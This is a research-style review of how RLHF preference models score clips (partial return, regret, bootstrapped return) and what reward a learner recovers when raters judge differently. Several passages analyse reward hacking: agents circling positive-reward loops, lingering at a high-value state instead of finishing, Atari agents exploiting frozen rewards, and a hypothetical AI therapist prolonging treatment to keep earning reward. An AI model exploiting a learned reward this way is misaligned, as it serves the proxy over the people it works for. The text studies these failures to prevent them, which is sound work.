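Both studies used small grid games with simple rules. People could see the whole map, including the destination and the routes the van had not taken. Someone watching a short video of a robot may not know what else it could have done, which would make regret much harder to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name robotics as an area for future experiments.

Christiano and colleagues had raters compare videos of simulated robots but fitted only the summed-reward model, so the results do not show which score the raters had in mind.

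Teaching people the reward let the researchers check the learned reward against the true one. It also made the task unlike most uses of RLHF, where raters bring their own goals and aren't given a value for each move. Participants could add up a score from the values they had just learned, such as −2 for brick and +1 for a coin, while someone judging whether a backflip looks good has no such numbers.

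The two studies also share four authors: Knox, Hatgis-Kessell, Booth and Stone. The later control groups therefore repeat the earlier test with new people, but not independently. Hatgis-Kessell's 2025 work with other colleagues on repairing reward functions also relies on the 2022 result without testing it on people. Hatgis-Kessell and these colleagues cited that result when they decided not to simulate raters who compare short segments by partial return. They would have preferred to simulate regret, but calculating it took too much computation in tasks such as controlling traffic or insulin doses.

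Both human studies also calculated the value of a position by assuming that the van would drive perfectly from there. People watching a van wander may instead expect it to keep wandering. The experiments did not include a model based on what people expect to happen next.

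## Scoring a segment by reward plus expected future (bootstrapped return)

Someone who watches twenty moves of a chess game will probably judge them partly by who now seems likely to win. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, build a preference model on such expectations. They score a segment by its **bootstrapped return**, which is its partial return plus the future reward that the rater expects from its last state:

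S(A) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ).

Unlike V* in the regret model, V is whatever future reward the rater expects, even if the rater is wrong. The term "bootstrapped return" comes from reinforcement learning, where "bootstrapping" means using an estimate of later rewards in place of the rewards themselves.

Knox and colleagues had briefly tried a version with V*, because they found it plausible that people ignore where a segment starts. Marklund and Van Roy collected no human answers, but they cite suggestive evidence from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, in which the fitted rewards seemed to include future reward.

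### A rater who is wrong about the environment

The main example is a robot looking for treasure in a small grid. The rater may believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Suppose the grid is actually a row of eight squares with a wall at the left end, the robot on square 2 and the treasure on square 8. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the treasure adds 10 and ends the task.

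Clip A shows one step left, to square 1. Clip B shows two steps right, to square 4.

| Clip | Partial return | V, if the rater knows about the wall | Bootstrapped return | V, if the rater believes the grid wraps | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| B | −2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Under partial return, the rater's beliefs don't affect the prediction, which is a 73% preference for A. Under bootstrapped return, the model predicts that a rater who knows about the wall prefers B 88% of the time, while one who believes in wrapping prefers A 98% of the time.

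A rater who judges by regret and believes in wrapping also prefers A 98% of the time, because two steps left then look like the shortest route. Suppose the learning program assumes regret and computes it with the wall in place. Stepping left is then a mistake under the true rewards, so those rewards don't fit the rater's answers, and the program infers a reward at the left end that isn't there. An agent trained on this reward goes to the left end and pushes against the wall, although the rater only wanted the treasure.

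If a program assumes that the rater scores clips by bootstrapped return, it estimates r and V separately, so it can explain the preference for A by a high V on square 1. It can distinguish a high V from a high reward by comparing clips that end on the same square. For example, one clip might show the robot stepping from square 2 to square 1 and back, and another might show a single step from square 3 to square 2. V(2) adds the same amount to both scores, so the preference depends only on the rewards, and the rater prefers the single step 73% of the time. If square 1 held a reward of 5, the rater would prefer the two-step clip.

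The program can then discard V and plan with the learned rewards and its own knowledge of the wall, so the robot goes right. Marklund and Van Roy call this disentangling goals from beliefs. In chess, a rater may usually prefer clips in which the opponent loses the queen, but a program should value the capture only as a means of winning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score, with V*, to study the harm from confusing value with reward.

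### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general under two axioms. The axioms link preferences between segments, which researchers can ask about, to preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over infinite trajectories), which matter for choosing a policy.

1. **Reward representation.** Some reward function ranks lotteries as the rater does. One lottery ranks above another if its expected discounted reward is higher as the discount factor approaches 1. In effect, the lottery with the higher average reward per step wins, and if the averages are equal, the one with the larger total lead wins.
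2. **Alignment.** The rater imagines the future as following one policy and one set of rules for the environment. The rater prefers segment A to segment B exactly when they would prefer A followed by this imagined future to B followed by it. In the imagined future, the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on the starting state.

The theorem has two parts. First, some pair of functions r and V ranks all segments by bootstrapped return exactly as the rater does. Second, in every such pair, r also ranks lotteries as the rater does. Both parts hold even if the imagined policy and rules are completely wrong.

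To prove the first part, we subtract the imagined future's average reward per step from every reward. This average doesn't depend on the segment, so the adjusted rewards average out to zero in the distant future, and their expected sum from any state, V, is finite. The imagined trajectory is therefore worth the sum of the adjusted rewards inside the segment plus V at the segment's last state, which is a bootstrapped return.

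The second part requires showing that no essentially different reward function fits the same answers. Consider only segments that end in one particular state, so that V cancels. Suppose two reward functions both fit the rater's answers. Rescale each so that its worst step is worth 0 and its best step is worth 1, and suppose some other step is then worth 0.6 under one function and 0.4 under the other. Compare a long segment that repeats this step with an equally long one that is half best steps and half worst steps. The two functions rank these segments in opposite orders, so they can't both fit the rater's answers.

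The learned reward function can therefore differ from the true one only by a positive factor and an added constant, neither of which affects the ranking of infinite trajectories. The constant was a problem for partial return because some trajectories were longer than others. The theorem applies to a task that ends at a goal only if the program treats the time after the goal as further steps and learns their reward too.

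The theorem also covers raters who never err. With one-step clips, their answers under partial return could not show whether to take a gamble that ends in a loss of 10 or a win. A longer segment can contain the gamble's outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. A clip with one win and one loss scores +1 if a win is worth 11 and −1 if a win is worth 9, so comparing it with two safe rounds reveals whether the gamble is worth taking.

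But the game in that example ends after one round, so it could never produce such a clip. In the theorem, a segment can be any sequence of states and actions, even an impossible one. In the row of squares, the proof might need a clip in which the robot steps from square 2 to square 3 a hundred times without going back. Marklund and Van Roy note that short segments are enough if errors follow the logistic curve, but then the result again depends on the exact form of the noise.

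### Consequences that last

The last condition in the second axiom amounts to assuming that the rater believes a segment affects the future only temporarily. The proof requires this assumption because otherwise there would be no single average reward to subtract.

Some irreversible events satisfy this condition. In the delivery game, hitting a sheep and reaching the destination both end the game, and nothing happens afterward, so all futures end up the same. But suppose a household robot earns a reward of 1 on every day it works, and one clip ends with the robot broken beyond repair. The rater then expects a loss of 1 per day forever. Under the first axiom, nothing inside a clip could make up for this loss. No bootstrapped return can describe this rater, because enough reward inside a clip would outweigh any finite difference in V.

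The axiom is also too strict because, taken literally, it can exclude a rater who judges by partial return, for whom V is zero everywhere. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge this and fix it by adding a fictitious state with no reward and letting the rater imagine that the process moves there as soon as the clip ends. The theorem then applies, and its conclusion holds for the real states.

The same device helps with the broken robot if the rater doesn't look infinitely far ahead. Suppose the rater imagines a 1% chance each day that everything moves to the fictitious state. The working robot is then worth 100 more than the broken one, which a finite V can express. So the theorem allows for serious and long-lasting harm, but not for harm that the rater regards as permanent.

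The axiom also assumes that the rater imagines the same policy after every segment, which seems harder to defend. Clips that end in the same state then have the same expected future, even if one shows a skilled agent and the other a clumsy one.

### Learning from simulated raters

To see how much data the method needs, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, with a reward of 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other believed the grid wrapped around, which would put every corner close to the goal.

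The raters compared short random walks, and their errors followed the logistic curve exactly. The program estimated a reward and a value for each of the 25 squares. To make the problem harder, the researchers removed pairs that ended on the same square.

The program recovered the same reward function from each rater's answers, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root mean squared error to 0.1, with the learned rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1. That is accurate enough to locate the goal, because giving the highest reward to a wrong square would by itself cause an error of at least 0.2. Still, 15,000 comparisons is a lot for 50 unknown numbers, and nearly three times what Christiano and colleagues used for each Atari game.

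Learning was slower when the researchers multiplied the rater's values by 2, 4 or 8, because differences in V then had more influence on the answers than differences in reward. Learning was faster when all segments ended on the same square, especially when the values were large. A project could use this by pairing segments that end in the same state, although the last states of two video clips of a real robot almost never match exactly.

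### If raters judge by another score

A program has to assume some score before anyone knows which one raters use. Marklund and Van Roy therefore ask whether the program can still learn a suitable reward function from unlimited answers if raters use a different score from the one it assumes. Their analysis assumes that the program knows how the environment works.

| Raters judge by | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
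|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return works for raters who judge by partial return because the program can set V to zero. The drawback is that the program has to learn from the data that V is zero.

Their counterexample for regret has a good state and a bad state. Each step spent in the good state gives a slightly negative reward, moving from it to the bad state gives zero, and each step in the bad state gives -1. A rater who judges single steps by partial return prefers moving to the bad state over staying in the good one. A program that assumes the rater is judging by regret infers that moving is the better decision, so the agent leaves the good state.

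When raters judge by regret and their beliefs are correct, a program that assumes either of the other scores learns the optimal advantages and treats them as rewards. In the same environment, this doesn't change how policies rank, because a policy's total advantage from a given state equals its true return minus V* of that state, and V* is the same for every policy. But if a regret-based rater believes in wrapping, the advantages are wrong, and all three programs learn to reward pushing against the wall.

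The fourth row shows how the choice of pairs can lead a program that assumes partial return to learn the wrong rewards. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and ends in a state that the rater values at 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and ends in a state valued at −1. The scores are 1 and −0.5, so the rater prefers the first action 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough in the training data, the program learns that the first action has the higher reward.

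Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table, but it separates goals from false beliefs only if raters do not judge by regret. Bootstrapped return and regret differ in how they treat the segment's first state.

### Where a segment starts

In the earlier grid, where each step has a reward of −1, agent A starts ten steps from the goal and takes two good steps, ending eight steps away. Agent B starts three steps from the goal and takes two bad steps, ending five steps away. We assume the rater expects optimal behavior afterward.

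| Score | A | B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | Even split |
| Bootstrapped return | −10 | −7 | 95% prefer B |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | 98% prefer A |

Bootstrapped return ranks B higher because B is still closer to the goal, even though both of its steps were mistakes, whereas regret ranks A higher because A contains no mistakes. Either ranking is reasonable, since "better" can refer to the agent's prospects or to how well it acted.

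The weights that Knox and colleagues fitted to people's answers suggest a compromise. Before rescaling, they were 0.34 for the reward inside the segment, 0.32 for the value of its end and −0.18 for the value of its start. Applied to this pair, they predict that 57% of people would prefer A. The weights come from one driving game, so the exact figure means little, but people may be close to evenly split on a pair where both models predict that nearly everyone would agree.

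The control groups in the later study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can't show whether people's preferences follow regret or bootstrapped return with V*. Both vans in each pair started on the same square, so the two models make the same predictions.

Marklund and Van Roy suggest that one could extend their model by adding a separate number for each starting state. This could fit people who give the start partial weight, but the program would learn less about the reward. In real clips, it could no longer distinguish a reward of −1 for every step from a reward of 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away, because the start and end terms could account for the difference. Scoring by regret has the same limitation.

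### Which scores fit reward-rational choice

In the formalism of Jeon and colleagues, the grounding function assigns a behavior to each option, and the choice depends on the expected rewards of those behaviors. We can tell from the definitions alone which of the rival scores fit this scheme.

Suppose the grounding maps a segment to that segment followed by the continuations the rater imagines. The segment's expected reward is then the bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards in the segment plus the expected reward after it. With two options and β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives exactly the formula that Marklund and Van Roy use. Partial return is the special case in which the rater imagines that no reward follows the segment. The standard and bootstrapped models are both instances of reward-rational choice and differ only in the grounding.

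Regret fits less easily. With certain outcomes, minus the regret of a segment is

[partial return + V*(end)] − V*(start).

The part in brackets is the reward of the segment followed by optimal behavior, so a grounding can produce it. The starting value is the reward the agent would have earned by acting optimally from the beginning, which no continuation of the segment contains.

If two segments start in the same state, bootstrapped return and regret favor the same one by the same margin, because the starting state's value cancels. The grid's original segments both start three steps from the goal. Their bootstrapped returns are −3 and −7 and their regrets are 0 and 4, a difference of 4 in each case. If the segments start in different states, as for agents A and B, the two scores can favor opposite segments.

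When outcomes depend on chance, regret has one further link to the formalism. In a footnote, Jeon and colleagues mention a variant in which options stand for actions instead of trajectories, and the choice probability rises with the action value Q*. For two one-step segments from the same state *s*, the regret model depends on

regret(B) − regret(A) = [V*(s) − Q*(s, b)] − [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b),

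where *a* and *b* are the actions taken in A and B. This is the footnote's rule with β = 1. In the lottery example, both formulas therefore give the same 73% preference for not buying a ticket. The match does not extend to longer segments in general, because they can pass through different states whose values do not cancel.

| Score | What a segment stands for | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | The segment, with nothing of value afterward | Always |
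| Bootstrapped return | The segment and the future that the rater imagines | Always |
| Regret, certain outcomes | The segment, then optimal behavior | Both segments start in the same state |
| Regret, random outcomes | The action taken | One-step segments from the same state, scored by Q* |

This classification shows that replacing partial return with regret can change more than the grounding, because regret may compare what happened with what could have happened. It isn't evidence about which score people use.

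### Extrapolating from the agent in the clip

The score in SP3O, which Assmus and colleagues published in August 2026, also includes an expected future, but one in which the agent keeps following the policy that produced the clip. For a segment of L steps, the score is the discounted reward of all steps but the last, plus

γᴸ⁻¹ · [Q(s, a) + ξ].

Here *s* and *a* are the last state and action, and Q is the value of taking that action and then following the agent's current policy. The error ξ represents the rater's misjudgment and can lie anywhere between −ν and ν, where ν is fixed.

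SP3O uses preferences to train the policy directly, without fitting a reward function. It collects several answers about each pair and converts the share of raters who prefer a segment into a difference in score. If 73% prefer A, the difference is 1. It then adjusts the policy to make the actions in better segments more likely. Raters' false expectations about what follows a segment can therefore cause errors in training, whereas Marklund and Van Roy's method can separate those expectations from the reward and discard them.

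Assmus and colleagues prove that if raters judge the future correctly, segments give the same direction for improving the policy as complete trajectories. They also show that discounting shrinks the rater's misjudgment more in longer segments. With γ = 0.99, a limit of ν on the misjudgment becomes 0.96 · ν for 5-step segments and 0.61 · ν for 50-step ones. But in the same viewing time, a rater can judge only a tenth as many 50-step segments as 5-step ones, which makes the bound on the sampling error about three times as large. In their simulated running task, the best segment length accordingly rose with the amount of behavior the raters could watch.

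The experiments compared SP3O with three methods that use whole trajectories, on three simulated robots. In the longest version of each task, SP3O beat all three methods with at least one of the segment lengths tried. However, the program calculated the future part of the score from the rewards the agent actually collected after the clip, so the simulated rater did not have to predict anything. The experiments show that good predictions would be useful, but they did not test whether people can make them.

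People might also expect a different future from the one the algorithm assumes. Someone who sees agent B take two bad steps may expect it to wander for another 20 steps, which gives a score of −22 without discounting. If they expect agent A to continue well, its score is −10, and they prefer A, as the regret model predicts. But both clips in an SP3O pair come from the same policy, so it would be a misjudgment to attribute one to a good agent and the other to a bad one.

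### What each score requires of the rater

The models ask for quite different kinds of knowledge.

| Score | What the rater judges beyond the clip's rewards | What happens if the rater is wrong about it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Nothing | – |
| Bootstrapped return | How things will go on from the last state | The program can still recover the reward, given enough data |
| SP3O's score | How the agent's current policy will do from there | The mistake affects the policy, though less for longer clips |
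| Regret | How well the agent could have done | The program can infer a false goal |

Assmus and colleagues argue that predicting one policy takes less knowledge than judging regret, because the rater only has to understand the situations that policy leads to. Bootstrapped return requires even less accuracy, but the rater must be consistent, expecting the same future whenever a clip ends in the same state. The rater must also be able to see the states on which the reward depends.

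Real raters may not be that consistent. An attentive rater who saw a clip of the robot bumping into the left wall would learn that the grid doesn't wrap, and their V would change partway through the dataset. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modeling a rater who updates their beliefs while watching, but leave this to future work.

People also have different expectations, and RLHF projects usually combine their answers. In the simulations, the program learned from each rater separately. If it had fitted a single V to the combined answers, no value for the corner squares would have suited both raters. A project could fit a separate V for each person, which would take more data, or use pairs of segments that end in the same state, so that the expectations cancel.

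## What the standard model learns when raters judge by something else

Standard RLHF assumes that raters judge clips by partial return. If they instead judge by regret or bootstrapped return, RLHF still learns a function that predicts their answers, and the agent still maximizes that function as if it were the reward. Knox and colleagues show that regret-based answers yield the optimal advantage, which is a fairly harmless substitute for reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that answers based on bootstrapped return can yield the state value, which can make an agent perform as badly as possible.

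### Optimal advantage in place of reward

The standard model and the regret model have the same structure. Each assigns a number g(s, a) to every step, adds up the numbers in each segment and applies the logistic function to the difference between the two sums. In the standard model, g is the reward. In the regret model, g is the optimal advantage A*, because a segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages. Training minimizes the same loss in both cases, so if raters judge by regret, the best-fitting g is A*, and standard RLHF then trains the agent with A* as its reward.

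Knox and colleagues prove that the exact A* has the same optimal policies as the true reward:

1. In every state, at least one action has an advantage of 0, and no action has more.
2. An agent that receives A* as its reward can therefore never collect more than 0 in total, and it collects exactly 0 by always acting optimally. Every state now has a value of 0.
3. The new value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is A*(s, a) + γ · 0 = A*(s, a).
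4. An action is therefore optimal under the new reward exactly when its advantage is 0, which is when it was optimal under the true reward.

γ drops out in the third step, so the discount factor used to train the agent no longer affects which policies are optimal. This removes a problem with one-step clips, where comparisons based on partial return could not determine the discount factor.

The third step also explains why A* is easy to learn from. With the true reward of −1 per step, an agent in the grid has to explore to find out which direction leads to the goal. Under A*, a step toward the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2, so the agent can tell them apart immediately.

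Ng, Harada and Russell had described this effect in 1999 in their work on **potential-based shaping**. This method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from *s* to *s′*, where the potential Φ is a function of the state. These additions cancel along a trajectory, apart from terms for its start and end, and leave the optimal policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell singled out V* as a particularly good potential. With Φ = V*, the expected reward of a step becomes Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is A*.

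Knox and colleagues measured the effect on 100 grids with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents learned fastest from the exact advantage, more slowly from an estimate fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons, and slowest from the true reward. The test somewhat favored the advantage, because the researchers had tuned the algorithm on learned advantage functions and initialized all its value estimates to 0, which is the correct value for optimal actions under A*. Taking the action with the highest estimated advantage worked better still and required no reinforcement learning.

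Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why standard RLHF works well even though partial return describes people's answers poorly, and they interpret language-model training in the same way. But the advantage is a good substitute only in the environment where the raters judged. In the grid, an agent trained on it would ignore a better exit added later.

### Loops with positive reward

In practice, the program learns only an estimate of A*. If the highest estimate in every state is 0, the proof still applies, and an agent that maximizes total reward takes the action with the highest estimate. Knox and colleagues confirmed this in 90 small grids by subtracting each state's highest estimate from all the estimates for that state.

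When clips are equally long, adding a constant to every step changes no prediction, so standard comparisons do not keep the highest estimate at 0. Suppose that 60% of the steps in the stored clips lead away from the goal, and that the program shifts the fitted values to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did. The advantages average −1.2, so the program adds 1.2 to each. A step toward the goal now earns 1.2 and a step away earns −0.8.

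Stepping away from the goal and back then earns a total of 0.4. Walking to the goal from three steps away earns 3.6 and ends the task. Ten round trips earn 4.0, and the agent can keep making more. It therefore never goes to the goal, even though the estimates still rank the right action highest in every state.

Knox and colleagues define a loop as a segment that starts and ends in the same state. If some loop has a positive total reward, an agent that does not discount future rewards avoids finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total reward, the agent always finishes, even when continuing forever would be better.

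This prediction was tested in 1,080 runs. In 1,005 of them, treating the estimated advantage as reward performed the same as taking the action with the highest estimated advantage. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better, and in the remaining two the difference was small. However, the grids had only 3 to 10 squares. The paper also does not establish what makes the loops positive or negative, so a designer cannot predict the bias in advance.

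To address this, they include clips that run past the end of the task into an **absorbing state**, where every further step has a reward of 0. This is the earlier fix for raters who judge by partial return, and it also helps when they judge by regret.

Raters who judge by regret split evenly between two clips of two steps each when neither contains a mistake. In one clip, the agent reaches the goal on its first step and then stays in the absorbing state. In the other, it takes two steps toward the goal without reaching it. If the estimates are 1.2 too high everywhere except in the absorbing state, the clips score 1.2 and 2.4, and the model predicts that 77% of raters prefer the second. Training reduces this error by moving the estimates back toward zero.

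In 30 larger grids with simulated raters, these clips moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Agents that treated the estimates as rewards did poorly without the clips, and adding them improved performance significantly at every dataset size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. The clips made little difference to agents that just took the highest-rated action, because adding a constant does not change which action ranks first.

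A designer could instead subtract each state's highest estimate, as in the 90-grid test, but Knox and colleagues advise against this because it is safe only if raters judge by regret. If they judge by partial return in the original grid, every step has a fitted reward of −1. The subtraction turns every reward into 0, and the agent has no reason to go to the goal. Including absorbing-state clips does not require choosing between the two models, but it often leaves an arbitrary bias toward or against finishing. Knox and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the standard model is safe.

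### Value in place of reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study an agent that moves among three states. In the common state, it earns 0 and can stay or try to move on, which succeeds with probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the means state, where it earns −1 and can stay or move on to the end state. There it earns a large reward M and then returns to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

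In the illustration, M = 20 and ε = 1/15. If the agent always tries to move on, a full round takes 17 steps on average: 15 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The agent earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or 1.12 per step. If it stays at the means forever, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

In a task that never ends, the value of a state measures how much more reward the agent will collect from there than it would at the long-run average rate. Only differences between values matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. The end gives a reward of 20, compared with an average of 1.12 per step, so its value is 20 − 1.12 = 18.88. The means gives a reward of −1 and leads to the end, so its value is −1 − 1.12 + 18.88 = 16.76. The means is therefore nearly as valuable as the end, although its own reward is negative.

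Suppose the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and this value. The table shows the learned reward the agent would receive per step.

| Weight on value | Staying at the means | Completing rounds | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 1.12 | Completes rounds |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.22 | Completes rounds |
| 15% | 1.66 | 1.26 | Stays at the means |
| 100% | 16.76 | 2.10 | Stays at the means |

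The agent switches at a weight of about 12.6%. If the end is worth 200 and leaving the common state takes 150 steps on average, it switches at about 1.2%. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that any fixed weight on value, however small, makes the agent switch if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They also prove that the standard method can put all the weight on value. Suppose raters compare single steps from the same state *s* and judge by bootstrapped return, so that a step to *s′* scores r(s) + V*(s′). Both steps include r(s), so it cancels, and the answers depend only on the values of the next states. From the means, for example, raters prefer moving to the end over staying 89% of the time, because the values of those two states differ by 2.12.

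The program assumes partial return and estimates one reward for each state. The first state's reward cancels, so the program attributes the preference to the last state's reward and assigns the end a reward 2.12 higher than the means. From similar comparisons in the common state, it assigns the means a reward 16.76 higher than the common state. With unlimited data, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant.

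This proof requires the program to count the reward of the state where a clip ends. If the program counted only the reward of the state the agent leaves, it would give both clips the same score and learn nothing from the comparison.

If the learned reward equals value and ε = 1/15, the agent stays at the means whenever M is above about 1.08. Reaching the end is worthwhile whenever M is above 1, so the agent fails to reach it in nearly every case where it should.

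Longer clips contain more rewards but still only one final value, which should reduce the weight on value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy still expect severe failures, but they prove the result only for single steps. They also acknowledge that a reward learned in a real task is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value.

They expect the problem in environments where the agent cannot visit high-reward states often but can easily stay in, or return to, high-value states that give little reward. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patient first resists a compulsion for a minute or so, then for gradually longer periods. If the learned reward credits each short success, and a cured patient no longer needs the therapist, the therapist can get more reward by repeating the short exercises forever.

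### Why the two results differ

The difference comes partly from how raters judge, but the same answers can also produce either result. If two clips start in the same state and transitions are deterministic, the value of the starting state cancels, so regret-based raters give the same answers as raters who use bootstrapped return with V*. The result then depends on the kind of reward function the program fits.

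Let g(s, s′) be the fitted reward for a step from *s* to *s′*. Comparisons of single steps from the same state determine it only up to an unknown function of that state:

g(s, s′) = r(s) + V*(s′) + c(s).

The term c(s) does not affect any answer, because it adds the same amount to both clips. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in language-model training, where comparisons of responses to one prompt determine the reward only up to an added amount that depends on the prompt.

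If c(s) = −V*(s) up to a constant, g is the optimal advantage. If the reward can depend only on the state the agent enters, c(s) must cancel r(s), which forces the harmful solution, where g is the value V*(s′). A reward that depends on both states or on the action allows either solution.

The derivation agrees with both papers. Knox and colleagues let the reward depend on the action and use segments that start in random states. Their raters judge by regret, which subtracts the value of the starting state, so comparisons between different starting states determine c(s) up to a single constant. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use a reward that depends only on states, and their raters compare steps from a shared state.

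The table applies both substitutes to the three-state example.

| Step | True reward | Optimal advantage | Value of the state entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | −1.12 | 0 |
| Try to leave the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 or 16.76 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | −2.12 | 16.76 |
| Move from the means to the end | −1 | 0 | 18.88 |
| Return from the end to the common state | 20 | 0 | 0 |

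An agent rewarded with the advantage loses 2.12 on every step it stays at the means, while one rewarded with value gains 16.76. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which concerns rewarding visual agents for progress on long tasks, proves the general principle for rewards that depend only on the agent's level of progress before and after a step. Such a reward adds up to zero over every loop that returns the agent to its starting level if and only if it equals some function of the new level minus the same function of the old level.

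The advantage adds a difference in values to the true reward. These differences cancel around a loop, so the loop still earns its true reward relative to the average. This cancellation proves the rule in one direction. Using value itself as the reward breaks the rule. It rewards the agent at every step for the level of that value, so the agent can earn more by holding on to partial progress than by finishing.

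A more flexible reward function does not solve the problem if raters judge by bootstrapped return and single-step clips start in different states. The comparisons then rule out a separate c(s) for each state, and the program learns r(s) + V*(s′), which is the action value when outcomes are certain. In the three-state example, staying at the means then earns 15.76 per step, while completing rounds earns 3.21. In practice, clips often start in different states, and Assmus and colleagues note that in some environments they cannot start in the same one.

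The important question is therefore whether human raters subtract the value of the starting state. The weights fitted to people's answers in the delivery game suggest that people do so only partly: 1 for the reward in the segment, 0.94 for the value of the end state and −0.53 for the value of the starting state. If raters used these weights for single steps in the three-state example, staying at the means would earn 5.87 per step and completing rounds would earn 1.98. These numbers are only an illustration, because the weights come from a single game with three-step clips, but they show that subtracting only part of the starting state's value might not be enough.

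The two kinds of loop also need different remedies. In Knox and colleagues' work, the harm comes from errors in the estimates, mainly an arbitrary constant, and clips that run past the end of the task can reduce it. When the program incorrectly treats value as reward, the agent stays at the means even with unlimited data. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't help, because in a task that never ends it changes every policy's average reward by the same amount.

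### Early signs in learned rewards

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that agents in their simulated robotics tasks did slightly better with a reward fitted to 1,400 comparisons than with the true reward. They suggested that the fitted reward was positive for behavior that is "typically followed by high reward". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy cite this as evidence that learned rewards can express value.

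The 1,400 answers are weak evidence about human raters because they came from a program that compared the true rewards within each clip and did not anticipate later rewards. A reward fitted to such answers can still include future reward, because a useful movement often appears in the same clip as the reward it leads to, and the neural network can assign value to either one.

The same experiments offer some evidence from human raters. In Enduro, for example, raters favored any progress toward passing other cars. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the experimenters had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. But the Ant raters had been instructed to reward this means to the goal.

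The clearest signs come from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The researchers told raters to judge only the outcomes visible in a clip, yet the raters still seem to have rewarded how the agent played. In Pong and Breakout, raters gave hitting the ball priority over scoring points. Under the resulting reward, the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

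In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The rater also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The researchers hoped this feedback would encourage exploration, but it created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive behavior. In the shooting game Beamrider, human answers worked better than simulated ones, probably because the raters rewarded useful intermediate steps.

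These results fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. Raters may have wanted something different from the game's score, such as an agent that stays alive. The researchers also estimate that 5% to 10% of the human answers were mistakes, which were especially harmful in Montezuma's Revenge.

In another experiment, Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the learned reward and trained a new agent on it. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, the agent's true score fell while it learned to exploit the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that in Montezuma's Revenge the agent stays at the top of a ladder on the way to a key, much as their own agent stays at the means. In Private Eye, a detective game, it moves back and forth below a suspect's window instead of catching the suspect.

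However, these frozen rewards appear to have come from simulated answers based on the game's true score. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploits to imprecise timing, because a reward fitted to 25-step clips can assign points slightly too early or too late. The behavior at the ladder therefore shows that a misplaced reward can do harm, but it is not evidence that a rater's expectations caused the error.

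What raters judge by affects how well new comparisons can correct a reward that an agent is exploiting. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward, since new comparisons could otherwise correct it. A rater who counts only points gives no credit to a clip of an agent standing on a ladder, but one who judges by the agent's expected future may keep preferring that clip until they realize the agent will never get the key.

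More recent work provides only indirect tests. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined language models' preferences in 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states that led to two outcomes with different probabilities. In one scenario, one starting state had a 70% chance of the good outcome and the other had a 20% chance. A value function derived from rewards for the outcomes fitted the models' preferences increasingly well. AI raters may therefore also prefer a state for what it is likely to lead to, but the study did not fit a reward function to their comparisons or train an agent on one.

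Handwritten rewards can cause similar loops. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025), in their work on repairing reward functions, give the example of an agent in a racing task that keeps circling through checkpoints to collect points instead of finishing the race.

Their repair method starts with a human-written reward function and compares the resulting agent's behavior with that of a reference policy. Where the comparisons contradict the written reward, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. This can remove the incentive to loop, whatever caused it, but only after a rater sees a trajectory in which the agent loops.

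## The noise assumption and how raters err

A program can learn the wrong reward if its formula for raters' errors is wrong, even if it scores segments the same way the raters do. The Bradley-Terry model treats the probability that a rater prefers one segment to another as a logistic function of the difference between their scores, with the same β for every rater and pair.

Researchers can test these assumptions without knowing any rewards. The odds that a rater prefers A to B are the probability of that answer divided by the probability of the opposite one. Under the model, they equal exp(β · (S(A) − S(B))). Since S(A) − S(C) is the sum of S(A) − S(B) and S(B) − S(C), the odds multiply:

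odds(A ≻ C) = odds(A ≻ B) · odds(B ≻ C).

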